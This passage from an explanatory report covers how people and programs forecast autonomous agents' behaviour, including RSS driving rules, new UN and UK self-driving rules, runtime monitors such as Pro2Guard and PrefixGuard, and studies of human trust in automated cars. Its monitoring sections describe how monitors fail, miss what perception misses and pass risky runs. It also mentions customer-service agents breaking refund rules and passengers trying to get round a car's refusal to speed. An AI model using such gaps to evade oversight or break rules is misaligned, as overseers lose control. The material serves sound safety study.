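| Car in front might stop instantly | 68 m |
| Car behind can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Car behind takes 1.5 s to respond | 83 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the car behind must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

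The proof doesn't depend on a forecast of whether the car in front will brake. In the earlier example, a car was 10 metres behind a bus and both were moving at 8 metres a second. With the same assumptions, RSS requires a gap of 11.7 metres at that speed, so the car would already have had to drop back, even if its software predicted that the bus would keep moving. But RSS still relies on the bus's current position and speed, so the calculation will be wrong if the software gets those wrong.

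RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it leaves enough room for other people's reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on every side can't prevent another driver from swerving into it.

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that people can check than about how to drive safely. An auditor with recordings of speeds and positions can therefore calculate the minimum gap and check whether an opaque car kept to it, without access to the car's policy. She doesn't have to infer its goal or predict its exact position. If the car reliably follows the rule, she can also forecast that it will brake when the gap gets too small, which is the behaviour that people in front rely on.

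Large margins also have drawbacks. Other drivers may move into a 43-metre gap, and the car then has to drop back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic. Assuming that the car in front can brake harder makes the rule safer but less practical, so they want regulators to set such values.

### What "reasonably foreseeable" means

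In 2022, the engineers' association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider when they build a safety model like RSS, including how hard a vehicle in front might brake and how fast one alongside might move sideways. The standard leaves developers or regulators to choose the numbers for the place and conditions.

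The assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", not everything that is physically possible. Hard braking on a motorway is reasonably foreseeable, but a developer could reasonably leave out a car reversing towards you at speed in the fast lane. Somebody has to draw a line between these extremes. Assuming that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s² means treating harder braking as too rare to plan for.

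The braking limit in RSS is itself a forecast, and the ranking rule from conformal prediction could help test it. A regulator with 9,999 recordings of emergency braking could set the limit at the 9,990th smallest deceleration and expect the next driver to brake harder than that about one time in a thousand. She would face the same difficulty as the engineer with her circles. If newer cars have better brakes, or if many of the cars in front are driverless and stop more abruptly than people do, the limit from the old recordings will be too low. The mathematics of RSS would still be correct, but the following distance would be too short.

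### The new UN rules

A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that identical rules went to two votes because they fall under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle produced in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the 1958 agreement, but they were among 13 countries that added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

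The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

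The general concept is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Such a driver anticipates what other people will do, so a manufacturer would presumably have to show that its system does too. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers can explain how they determine and apply this concept, and no single approach is presumed to be best. A manufacturer might compare its system with a model of a good driver or a list of good driving behaviours. The guidance seems to leave room for arguments based on RSS or past forecast errors, as long as the manufacturer can defend its assumptions.

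### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. When assessing safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act says these principles should aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*.

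The third principle is that self-driving vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". This includes potential hazards, so a car that responds only once someone is in the road would probably not comply. The fifth is that they should "behave in a predictable manner", which includes behaving in ways that other road users understand and clearly signalling what they intend to do. This principle covers both predictable and legible movement, which roboticists treat as separate properties.

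The tenth principle addresses the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. When someone judges a vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers, or using data from them, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and the drivers should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. That makes sense for a safety standard, but a forecaster that learned only from such drivers would be badly prepared to predict those who are drunk, distracted or breaking the law.

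The draft has no numerical safety target. The government argues that early deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles have met one, which is the same problem as the engineer's shortage of recordings. The draft also has no measure of predictability. Examiners could judge predictability during a test drive, but they might not see the rare situations in which a car surprises people.

The government also left out explainability, which it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle better. A car could satisfy the current principles even if nobody could explain its decisions, as long as it drove well and people on the street could tell what it was about to do. The wording may still change, as the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

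Under the draft, a self-driving car has to be understandable to the other people on the road, most of whom won't have studied its record, so very cautious driving isn't enough to meet the fifth principle. One respondent to an earlier consultation warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around a car that seemed too cautious.

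## Forecasting a rule violation before it happens

An agent's owner may want enough warning to stop it before it breaks a rule. Many monitoring programs check only the agent's current or next action against a list of rules, which is often too late if the rule is "don't hit another vehicle". In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) describe a monitor that estimates the probability of a violation later in the run and intervenes when that probability gets too high. They tested it in simulation on household robots driven by language models and on automated vehicles.

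### From recorded runs to a warning

An engineer first describes each moment of the recorded runs with a few yes-or-no predicates, much as in a policy graph, but keeps only those that matter to the rule. For "don't heat a fork in the microwave", the engineer needs only two predicates, whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on. These combine into four states, and a fifth marks the end of the task.

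Pro2Guard then counts the transitions between states and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a table of how likely each state is to come next given the current one. Unlike a policy graph, the chain leaves out which action the agent took.

Violations can be so rare that the recordings contain none. Pro2Guard therefore adds a small amount to the count of every step the engineer considers possible. Suppose the agent has been in a state 20 times and could go from there to any of three states, one of which is unsafe, but has never gone to the unsafe one. Adding 1 to each of the three counts gives the unsafe step a probability of 1/23, or about 4%, instead of zero. With so few recordings, that 4% comes entirely from the amount the engineer chose to add.

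Pro2Guard calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the current state by adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead there, as with intention values. In the fork example, the probability is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. If the user has set a threshold of 5%, the monitor intervenes at that point, before the agent turns the microwave on. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or prompt the language model to reconsider. The calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, but Pro2Guard can do it in advance for every state and look up the result in 5 to 28 milliseconds.

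Wang and Sun also use a statistical bound to decide when they have enough recordings. In their example, the chain has ten states and the engineer wants 99% confidence that its estimated probabilities are within five percentage points of the true values. For one of the states, 400 recorded departures aren't enough, and she needs about 1,087.

The bound covers only errors from having too few recordings. It assumes that the predicates already contain everything relevant about the past. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a state that leaves out relevant history. About 14% of customer-service agent runs failed within three steps of being in that state. The risk was 10% for runs in which the agent had always looked something up between changes and was ready for another change, and 31% for runs in which it had made two changes without a lookup in between.

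Like an intention value, Pro2Guard's risk estimate also has no deadline, a limitation that Wang and Sun acknowledge.

### Fewer accidents and fewer finished tasks

For the household test, Wang and Sun chose tasks that could become dangerous. They ran each task five times without a monitor, five with Pro2Guard, and five with AgentSpec, the same group's earlier program for enforcing written rules.

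| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stopping the agent at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stopping the agent at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Pro2Guard, stopping the agent at 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Pro2Guard, asking the agent to reconsider at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at 10% risk prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but it also prevented 82% of the completions. Some of those completions would have been unsafe, because a run can finish its task and still be unsafe. But the monitor prevented 49 completions in every 100 runs, and only 41 of the 100 runs would have been unsafe without it. So it must have stopped between roughly 8 and 49 runs in every 100 that would have finished safely.

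With thresholds of 50% and 70%, Pro2Guard did worse than AgentSpec on both measures. It made the agent safer than the written rules did only when the threshold was low, and the agent then finished fewer tasks. Asking the agent to reconsider was the best compromise. With this version, the agent completed the task in 48% of all runs, which is 80.4% of the number it completed without a monitor. Wang and Sun describe this as maintaining 80.4% task completion.

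The driving test used Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that lead to a collision or a broken traffic law. With a threshold of 30%, Pro2Guard predicted all seven violations, between 0.8 and 38.7 seconds ahead. At 50% it still predicted all seven, but one of them only 0.01 seconds ahead. At 70% it predicted only one, a collision, 0.35 seconds ahead.

Because all seven scenarios were chosen for their violations, a monitor that sounded an alarm at the start of every drive would also have scored 100%, with the longest possible lead time. Pro2Guard's estimates for one scenario suggest that it came close to doing this. With no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, it put the risk of a collision at 42% when the car was moving and 47% when it was almost stationary. Both are above 30%, so the alarm would have sounded almost whatever the car did.

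The estimated chance of a crash is nearly 50%, far higher than on real trips, because the chain learned from dangerous scenarios. A chain that learned from ordinary drives would give much lower probabilities for the same states.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 ends in a violation. A monitor catches 95% of these, and raises false alarms in 2% of safe runs. In 100,000 runs there are 100 violations, of which it catches 95. It also raises false alarms in 2% of the 99,900 safe runs, which is 1,998. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are right, or about 4.5%. In general,

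P(violation | alarm) = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of runs that end in a violation), r is the share of violations the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe runs in which it raises a false alarm.

In a test like the household one, where 41% of unmonitored runs became unsafe, about 97% of the same monitor's alarms would be right because violations were so common. If violations occurred in only 1 run in 1,000, an engineer would have to cut false alarms from 2% of safe runs to about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be right.

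The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per run. A monitor that checks the agent 50 times in a run, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, will interrupt 64% of safe runs.

An alarm that is right 4.5% of the time can still be worth acting on. If stopping the agent does harm C, a violation does harm H, and stopping always prevents the violation, then stopping makes sense when the probability of a violation is above C/H. If a violation is 100 times as harmful as a stop, the threshold is 1%. A kitchen robot that pauses for a minute while its owner checks the microwave wastes little time, so its threshold can be very low. A needless emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous, so the threshold for a car there should be higher.

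A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. In the fork example, about 4 of 100 runs become unsafe. A 3% threshold triggers the alarm at the start of every run, which leaves the most time to act, but about 96 of the 100 alarms are false. A 5% threshold triggers it only once the fork is in the microwave, when the risk is 34%. If every unsafe run passes through that state, about 12 runs reach it, and only about 8 of those alarms are false. A 50% threshold triggers the alarm only when the fork is already heating.

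### Early warnings for software agents

Much of the research from 2026 is about predicting whether software agents, such as language models that repair code or search the web, will fail at their task. PrefixGuard, built by Huang and colleagues, turns each step of a run into a structured record. A small neural network reads the records in order and updates the estimated probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.

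Huang and colleagues trained and tested PrefixGuard on runs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agents and 39 language models. They used conformal prediction to set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would set off an alarm. At that threshold, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of the failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught at least 81% on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to be of much use. A language model asked directly to rate the risk did far worse than PrefixGuard, much as a language model had when forecasting the behavior of haggling agents.

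Predicting that an agent will fail its task is different from predicting that it will break a rule. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs by customer-service agents in a simulated shop against five rules, including one about which account a refund may go to. Agents broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and in 21 of the 265 successful ones. Even a perfect predictor of failure would have missed 21 of the 40 runs in which an agent broke a rule.

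Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well PrefixGuard performs on new tasks or agents, so it may partly have learned which tasks are hard. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show how much this can inflate a predictor's score. Researchers often use AUROC, the same kind of ranking score as for the haggling agents. Here it is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one.

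In one of their examples, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that takes no input from the runs gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The failed run has the higher risk in 81 of them, the two are tied in 18, and the successful run has the higher risk in one. Ties count as half, so the predictor scores 0.90. But it gives all ten attempts at a task the same risk, so it scores 0.50 on either task alone.

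Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then analysed large collections of repeated runs. Over 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared involved different tasks or different models. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored up to 0.945, about as high as the best recent monitors. When the comparison was limited to runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that used only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early to save computing power was worthwhile only at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 or higher. The monitors did better later in a run and with weaker agents.

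In the fork example, the initial 4% is the risk of the task, and the rise to 34% comes from watching this particular run. A score computed across different tasks can be high even if watching the runs doesn't improve the forecasts. The risk of a task can help an owner decide whether to give it to the agent, but not whether to stop the agent halfway through. The results may be less discouraging for violations than for failures, because some violations have an obvious warning sign, such as a fork in a microwave, while a programming agent's mistakes can look like ordinary work.

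Agents can also recover. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents doing web research to state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty they tested, including stated confidence, scored above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Li and colleagues think this is largely because agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. But the fourth search, which combined its clues, led it to the right man, and it finished at 95%.

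One recommendation is to wait for the final confidence and restart the run if it is low. This works for a research question, where the user can throw away a bad answer, but not when the agent's actions can't be undone.

A predictor can also withhold its verdict until it is confident. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested one that stopped a run only when it gave success or failure a probability above 90%. On two benchmarks, it stopped 45% and 37% of runs early, and correctly predicted the outcome of 84% and 90% of those. Calibrated probabilities would have made it right more than 90% of the time, so it was somewhat overconfident on the first benchmark. Stopping early saved 20% and 16% of the agents' steps.

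Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from a language model's internal activations after its first exchange with its environment, but an outside observer of an opaque agent cannot see those activations. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses only observable behaviour. It trains its monitor to distinguish the part of a run before the first serious uncorrected error from the part after it.

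Such training requires finding the error, which is hard. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted programming agents from intermediate points of failed runs to see how often they would succeed from there. They compared the results with the steps that four leading language models had marked as the first mistake. In 66% of cases, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Restarting measures risk more directly than counting similar states, but it only works if the agent can be run again from the same point, which is impossible with a car in traffic.

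Even a good forecast can do harm if it leads to bad interventions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor predicted failures well but still lowered the agents' success rate, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### Permission to continue

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a long-running model's actions and can pause the session. Under this kind of monitor, the agent may continue unless the monitor intervenes.

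That permission can be well founded even if most alarms are false. In the example with 100,000 runs, the monitor raises no alarm in 97,907 of them, and 5 of those end in a violation. The risk therefore falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000 if a whole run passes without an alarm. The absence of an alarm partway through a run is weaker evidence, because a single step can raise the risk from 4% to 34%.

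A monitor's permission to continue is not a reason to trust the agent. When Pro2Guard stopped the household agent at 10% risk, only 2.6% of runs became unsafe, but the agent's policy had not changed. Without the monitor, about 41% of its runs would be unsafe again. The 2.6% figure describes the agent and the monitor together, on tasks where stopping is safe and there is time to do it.

Wang and Sun also build a separate chain for each task or environment, so a low risk on one task is no evidence about the risk on another. After a software update, the owner has to record new runs before she can rely on the monitor again.

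A monitor that takes its predicates from a car's perception system can miss whatever that system misses. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, so the predicate "pedestrian ahead" would have evaluated to false until the car hit her.

Small risks also add up. If a company runs the agent in the example 100,000 times a day, about five violations a day will happen in runs the monitor allowed to continue.

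## Experiments on whether people can predict an agent and when they trust it

Pedestrians and passengers can predict an agent only from what they have seen it do and what its makers tell them, whereas a monitoring program can count what it did in thousands of recorded runs. Several experiments have measured how well people predict an agent under those conditions. Fewer have measured whether the help people get makes their trust better justified or merely increases it.

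### Predicting a tank's next target

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 students to predict what an agent would do in a simple war game. None studied computer science or had taken a course on AI, though 78% had spent at least ten hours on similar games. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map, surrounded by forts, cities and other tanks. Each turn, it had to attack one of four quarters of the map. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

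One group of students saw only the game and what the agent did. A second group also saw saliency maps, which show how much each object affected the agent's calculations. A third saw "reward bars", which show the points the agent estimated it would gain and lose by each choice, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, students predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did, and only then saw any explanation their group received. The explanations could therefore help them predict only later decisions.

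Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The students' accuracy ranged from below that to nearly 100%, depending mostly on which decision they were predicting. Almost everyone predicted the fifth decision correctly, because there was only one enemy to attack. On two other decisions, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. On another, the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city, and 77% of the students predicted wrongly. No group showed signs of improving with practice.

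At the end, the students wrote down how they thought the agent worked. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But they were the worst of the four groups at predicting three of the agent's decisions, and the students with no explanations were the best. Anderson and colleagues think the students who saw both kinds had too much to take in. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, reports that this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

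That is plausible, but three decisions are weak evidence. If the explanations had made no difference, those two groups would still have had a 1 in 12 chance of coming at the bottom and the top on any one decision, and about a 1 in 10 chance of doing so on at least three of the 14.

The reward bars probably did help students predict the three decisions that involved an enemy tank. Students who had seen the bars predicted all three better than those who hadn't. The agent gave very little weight to enemy tanks, and the bars showed that destroying a fort was worth more points than destroying a tank, a preference students could apply on a new map. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, also noticed a flaw in the agent: it predicted large penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. An auditor would want to know about that flaw, although it rarely changed what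 the agent did next.

Both kinds of explanation used information from inside the agent, which an observer of an opaque car can't see. Such an observer is more like the students who saw no explanations. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of those students predicted correctly.

### Choosing the goal from a list

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends testing explanations by what people can predict after seeing them, including the agent's next action, its final goal and the smaller goals along the way. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind for final goals. The researchers trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four aims: eating dots, eating energy pills and then ghosts, staying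 alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a moment from a game, with an explanation, and asked which aim the agent had.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

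Guessing would score 25%. The explanation that worked best was more video of the agent's behaviour. An auditor with a large collection of recordings of an opaque car could do something similar by finding the closest match to the current moment and playing what happened next. Even with the videos, only 11 of the 100 people identified all four goals they were asked about. People often thought the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts, because the two goals can lead to similar behaviour. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards and people could recognise it by the minus sign.

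People who read a description of the next action correctly identified the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, so they would have been right about that agent 36% of the time even if the descriptions had been uninformative. They apparently started with a strong expectation that an agent wants to live. That expectation is usually sensible, but it would mislead someone looking for an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The task was also easier than the one a pedestrian faces, because the true goal was always on the list.

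Participants were generally overconfident. Their ratings of how easy an explanation was to use and how well they understood it were unrelated to how often they were right. More confident answers were more often correct with the videos, but less often correct with the descriptions of the next action. A carmaker will therefore learn little about how well passengers understand the car by asking them.

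Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations designed for opaque agents help people predict an agent's next action. Their method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, follows the branch that leads to the agent's action, and has a language model turn that branch into a sentence. In their user study, people predicted the next action more accurately with these explanations and found them as helpful as ones written by an expert. A bystander couldn't use this method on a car, because training the tree also requires finding out what the agent would do in situations that the tree's own choices lead to, and a bystander can't put the car in those situations.

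Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the language model GPT-4 could explain and predict the behaviour of agents in a simulated rescue. In one set of 20 cases, its explanations based on the tree identified the agent's goal every time, but it predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time. When given raw examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree, it scored 75% on each task. In another set, it predicted 95% of next actions correctly with the tree and 60% with the raw examples. These samples are small, but the first set shows that correctly identifying an agent's goal does not guarantee a correct prediction of its next action.

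### What a pedestrian goes by

When experimenters test an explanation by asking participants to predict an agent's next action, the explanation must leave that action out, or participants could copy the answer. An external display on a car, by contrast, shows pedestrians that the car is about to stop, so they only have to decide whether to believe it. It isn't clear that pedestrians need such displays.

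In *Ghost driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat so that the car appeared to drive itself. They studied 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but still dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This suggests that they could get most of the information they needed from the car's movement, although people at a crosswalk already expect cars to stop.

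Displays on automated cars do seem to make pedestrians feel safer about crossing. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019), 28 people watched cars approach in virtual reality and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. When a car was going to yield, they felt safe for more of the time if it had a display. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes another study, in which an external display and slow driving both made pedestrians more willing to cross. However, these pedestrians never crossed in front of the car, so a wrong judgment would not have put them in danger.

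People can feel safer and be more willing to cross without getting better at predicting what a car will do. Suppose that, without a display, people step out in front of 60 of every 100 cars that are going to stop and 5 of every 100 that aren't. With one display, they step out in front of 90 of the cars that are going to stop and still only 5 of those that aren't, so they have become better at telling the cars apart. With another display, the numbers are 90 and 35, so they have mostly become bolder. An experiment in which every car stops would give both displays the same score.

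Experimenters also have to separate the effect of a car's signal from the effect of how it drives. In the virtual-reality study *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), some cars negotiated with the pedestrian and showed a yellow signal, while others didn't yield and showed a blue one. If colour and behaviour always go together, experimenters can't tell which one a pedestrian reacted to. To find out, they would need some cars that slow down without signalling and others that signal without slowing down.

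*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) models how hard human drivers braked or accelerated when they and an automated car approached the same junction. In 19 of the 31 groups considered, the model showed the expected pattern, in which the driver brakes as the automated car gets close and accelerates once the way is clear. With an automated car that yields, the driver first accelerated, then braked and waited, and finally accelerated again. The car yielded as a careful driver would, but apparently didn't make clear early enough that it would do so, since a driver who was sure of this would have had little reason to stop.

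### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

Pedestrians who correctly predict what an automated car will do can also keep it from moving. Camara and Fox (2022) point out in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that most automated cars treat pedestrians as obstacles and always stop or drive around them. They cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and a mathematical model that suggest pedestrians may take advantage of this once they understand it. If everyone on a busy street did so, the car would never get anywhere. This is another version of the robot freezing problem, caused here by people correctly predicting that the car will yield.

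Camara and Fox treat the encounter as a game of chicken, in which both sides want to go first and neither wants a collision. A pedestrian who cared only about her own costs would step out if

p × H < T

where p is the probability that the car won't give way, H is the cost to her if it doesn't, and T is the cost of waiting. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as waiting, she should wait unless the chance that the car will keep going is below 1 in 100,000. A car that she expects to yield every time is below that limit, so she goes.

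They conclude that a car may need to credibly threaten to hit people, or at least to cause them some smaller harm. By the same rule, if the harm were only ten times as bad as waiting, such as a fright, the car would have to inflict it on more than one in ten of the people who stepped out. It would have to carry out a threat of collision far less often, but regulators are unlikely to approve such a threat. Under Britain's draft safety principles, cars should also behave predictably, which rules out frightening people at random. A car could still be predictable without always giving way. For example, it could stop for everyone at crosswalks and, elsewhere, keep moving slowly towards people on the kerb while remaining able to stop.

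The rule also assumes that pedestrians calculate like this, and that they have had enough encounters to be sure how the car will behave. The studies that Camara and Fox cite cover what people would do, or what they did in particular places, but not how quickly the habit would spread through a city.

### Telling people what the car is doing, and why

A car has more opportunities to give messages to people inside it than to people outside. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested drivers in a simulated car that braked automatically and announced the braking in advance. When the message gave only the action ("The car is braking"), people drove poorly. They preferred messages that gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and drove better with them. Messages with both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The reason probably helps because a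 driver who knows there's an obstacle can predict what the car will do and what she may have to do herself if it fails.

People come up with their own explanations when a car gives none. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) interviewed users of semi-autonomous cars, who had theories about what the software was "thinking". One said that at complicated junctions it "would be trying to figure out which way to go". The same person thought that the "Aggressive" setting drove more like a human because people roll through stop signs. Another complained that the "Chill" setting came to a complete stop at speed bumps. Such theories may be wrong about the software and still lead to good predictions, as the Austin transport director's did for the school buses. Anyone who has noticed that the car stops at speed bumps can expect it to stop at the next one, but the driver behind may not have noticed.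 *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* points out that an unexpected full stop could cause a rear-end collision, even though it looks cautious.

People readily mention goals when they explain driving. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car had done. They asked for four kinds of answer: a plain description, the reason the car chose these actions to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what change to the scene would have made it act differently. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% used phrases that implied a purpose, such as waiting "to let" someone cross.

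Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. They rated explanations written in answer to the questions about goals and influences slightly higher than those written in answer to the questions about how things might have gone differently. Raters tended to give higher ratings to explanations they thought were more about the car's goals. This was the strongest predictor of their ratings, ahead of how much an explanation mentioned other road users or the road layout. However, this is a correlation, and people may think an explanation is more about goals because it is a good one.

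Gyevnar and colleagues told half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. This made no difference to the ratings or to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations. The researchers conclude that people are as ready to ascribe goals to automated cars as to human drivers. But every rater answered questions about quality and trust that described the car as self-driving, so the comparison covers only how people write explanations, not how they judge them.

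The effect on trust was weaker. Asking writers for the car's purpose, rather than for what might have gone differently, raised the trust score by an estimated 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. Raters scored how far they agreed that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car", which is narrower than trust in the car. Nobody checked whether they could judge this.

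The explanations people prefer can differ from the ones that help them predict best. Gyevnar and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Celar and Byrne, in which an algorithm judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Explanations of the form "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" were better at helping participants predict its decisions. That makes sense, because such an explanation describes a second case as well as the one that happened. But Gyevnar and colleagues' raters liked this kind least for cars. Knowing a car's goal should also help people predict what it will do in new situations, and might help more than this kind of explanation for something as complicated as driving. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that mention goals help people predict a car any better. There is also no evidence yet on whether the "what", "why"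 and "how" answers from the nuScenes policy graph would help, since Montese and colleagues left their user study to future work.

### Trusting a system that is wrong

If an explanation or display makes people trust a system more, they may be relying on it more only when it's right, or relying on it more whatever it does. Experimenters can tell which by including cases where the system is wrong. The two invented displays both raised crossings in front of stopping cars to 90%, and they differ only when the system is wrong.

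Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied decisions that people made with advice from an AI system, such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether or not it was correct. The decisions didn't involve driving, and people had more time to think than a pedestrian, who can seldom check a car's explanation before acting on it.

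Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggle to recognise when a language model has made up facts about an agent's behaviour. Their tree reduces these fabrications but doesn't eliminate them. A passenger told that the car slowed for a cyclist may therefore trust the car more, even if there was no cyclist and the car slowed because of a fault.

Ratings from people in cars can also mislead. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews research on cars that can reason about goals, talk to people and remember earlier trips. In a study it cites by Colley and colleagues, drivers didn't necessarily understand the situation better when they gave higher ratings to the information they got before taking control. In another, by Stampf and colleagues, passengers who could negotiate with an automated vehicle rated it favourably, but some tried to get around its refusal to speed. Those passengers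 may trust the car, but they don't accept the limits that make it safe.

### Trust after a surprise

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, studied how people react when an automated car's external display is wrong. Their 18 participants encountered automated cars in virtual reality, and for one group the displays were sometimes false. Participants trusted the cars highly from the start. False displays sharply reduced their trust and how safe they felt, but both recovered very quickly, and crossing behaviour followed the same pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was so small.

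A simple calculation shows how unusual such a quick recovery would be for someone who went by the evidence. Suppose a passenger starts with no idea of how often a car fails and has then had 200 trips without a failure. A standard estimate of the chance of failure on the next trip is

(failures + 1) / (trips + 2)

which comes to 1/202, or about 0.5%. The car fails on trip 201, and the estimate doubles to 2/203, or about 1%. It takes another 201 trips without a failure to bring it back to where it was. On these assumptions, warranted trust should fall only a little in absolute terms, because the car still succeeds about 99% of the time, but it should recover very slowly. Participants whose trust collapsed and then returned within one session did nearly the reverse.

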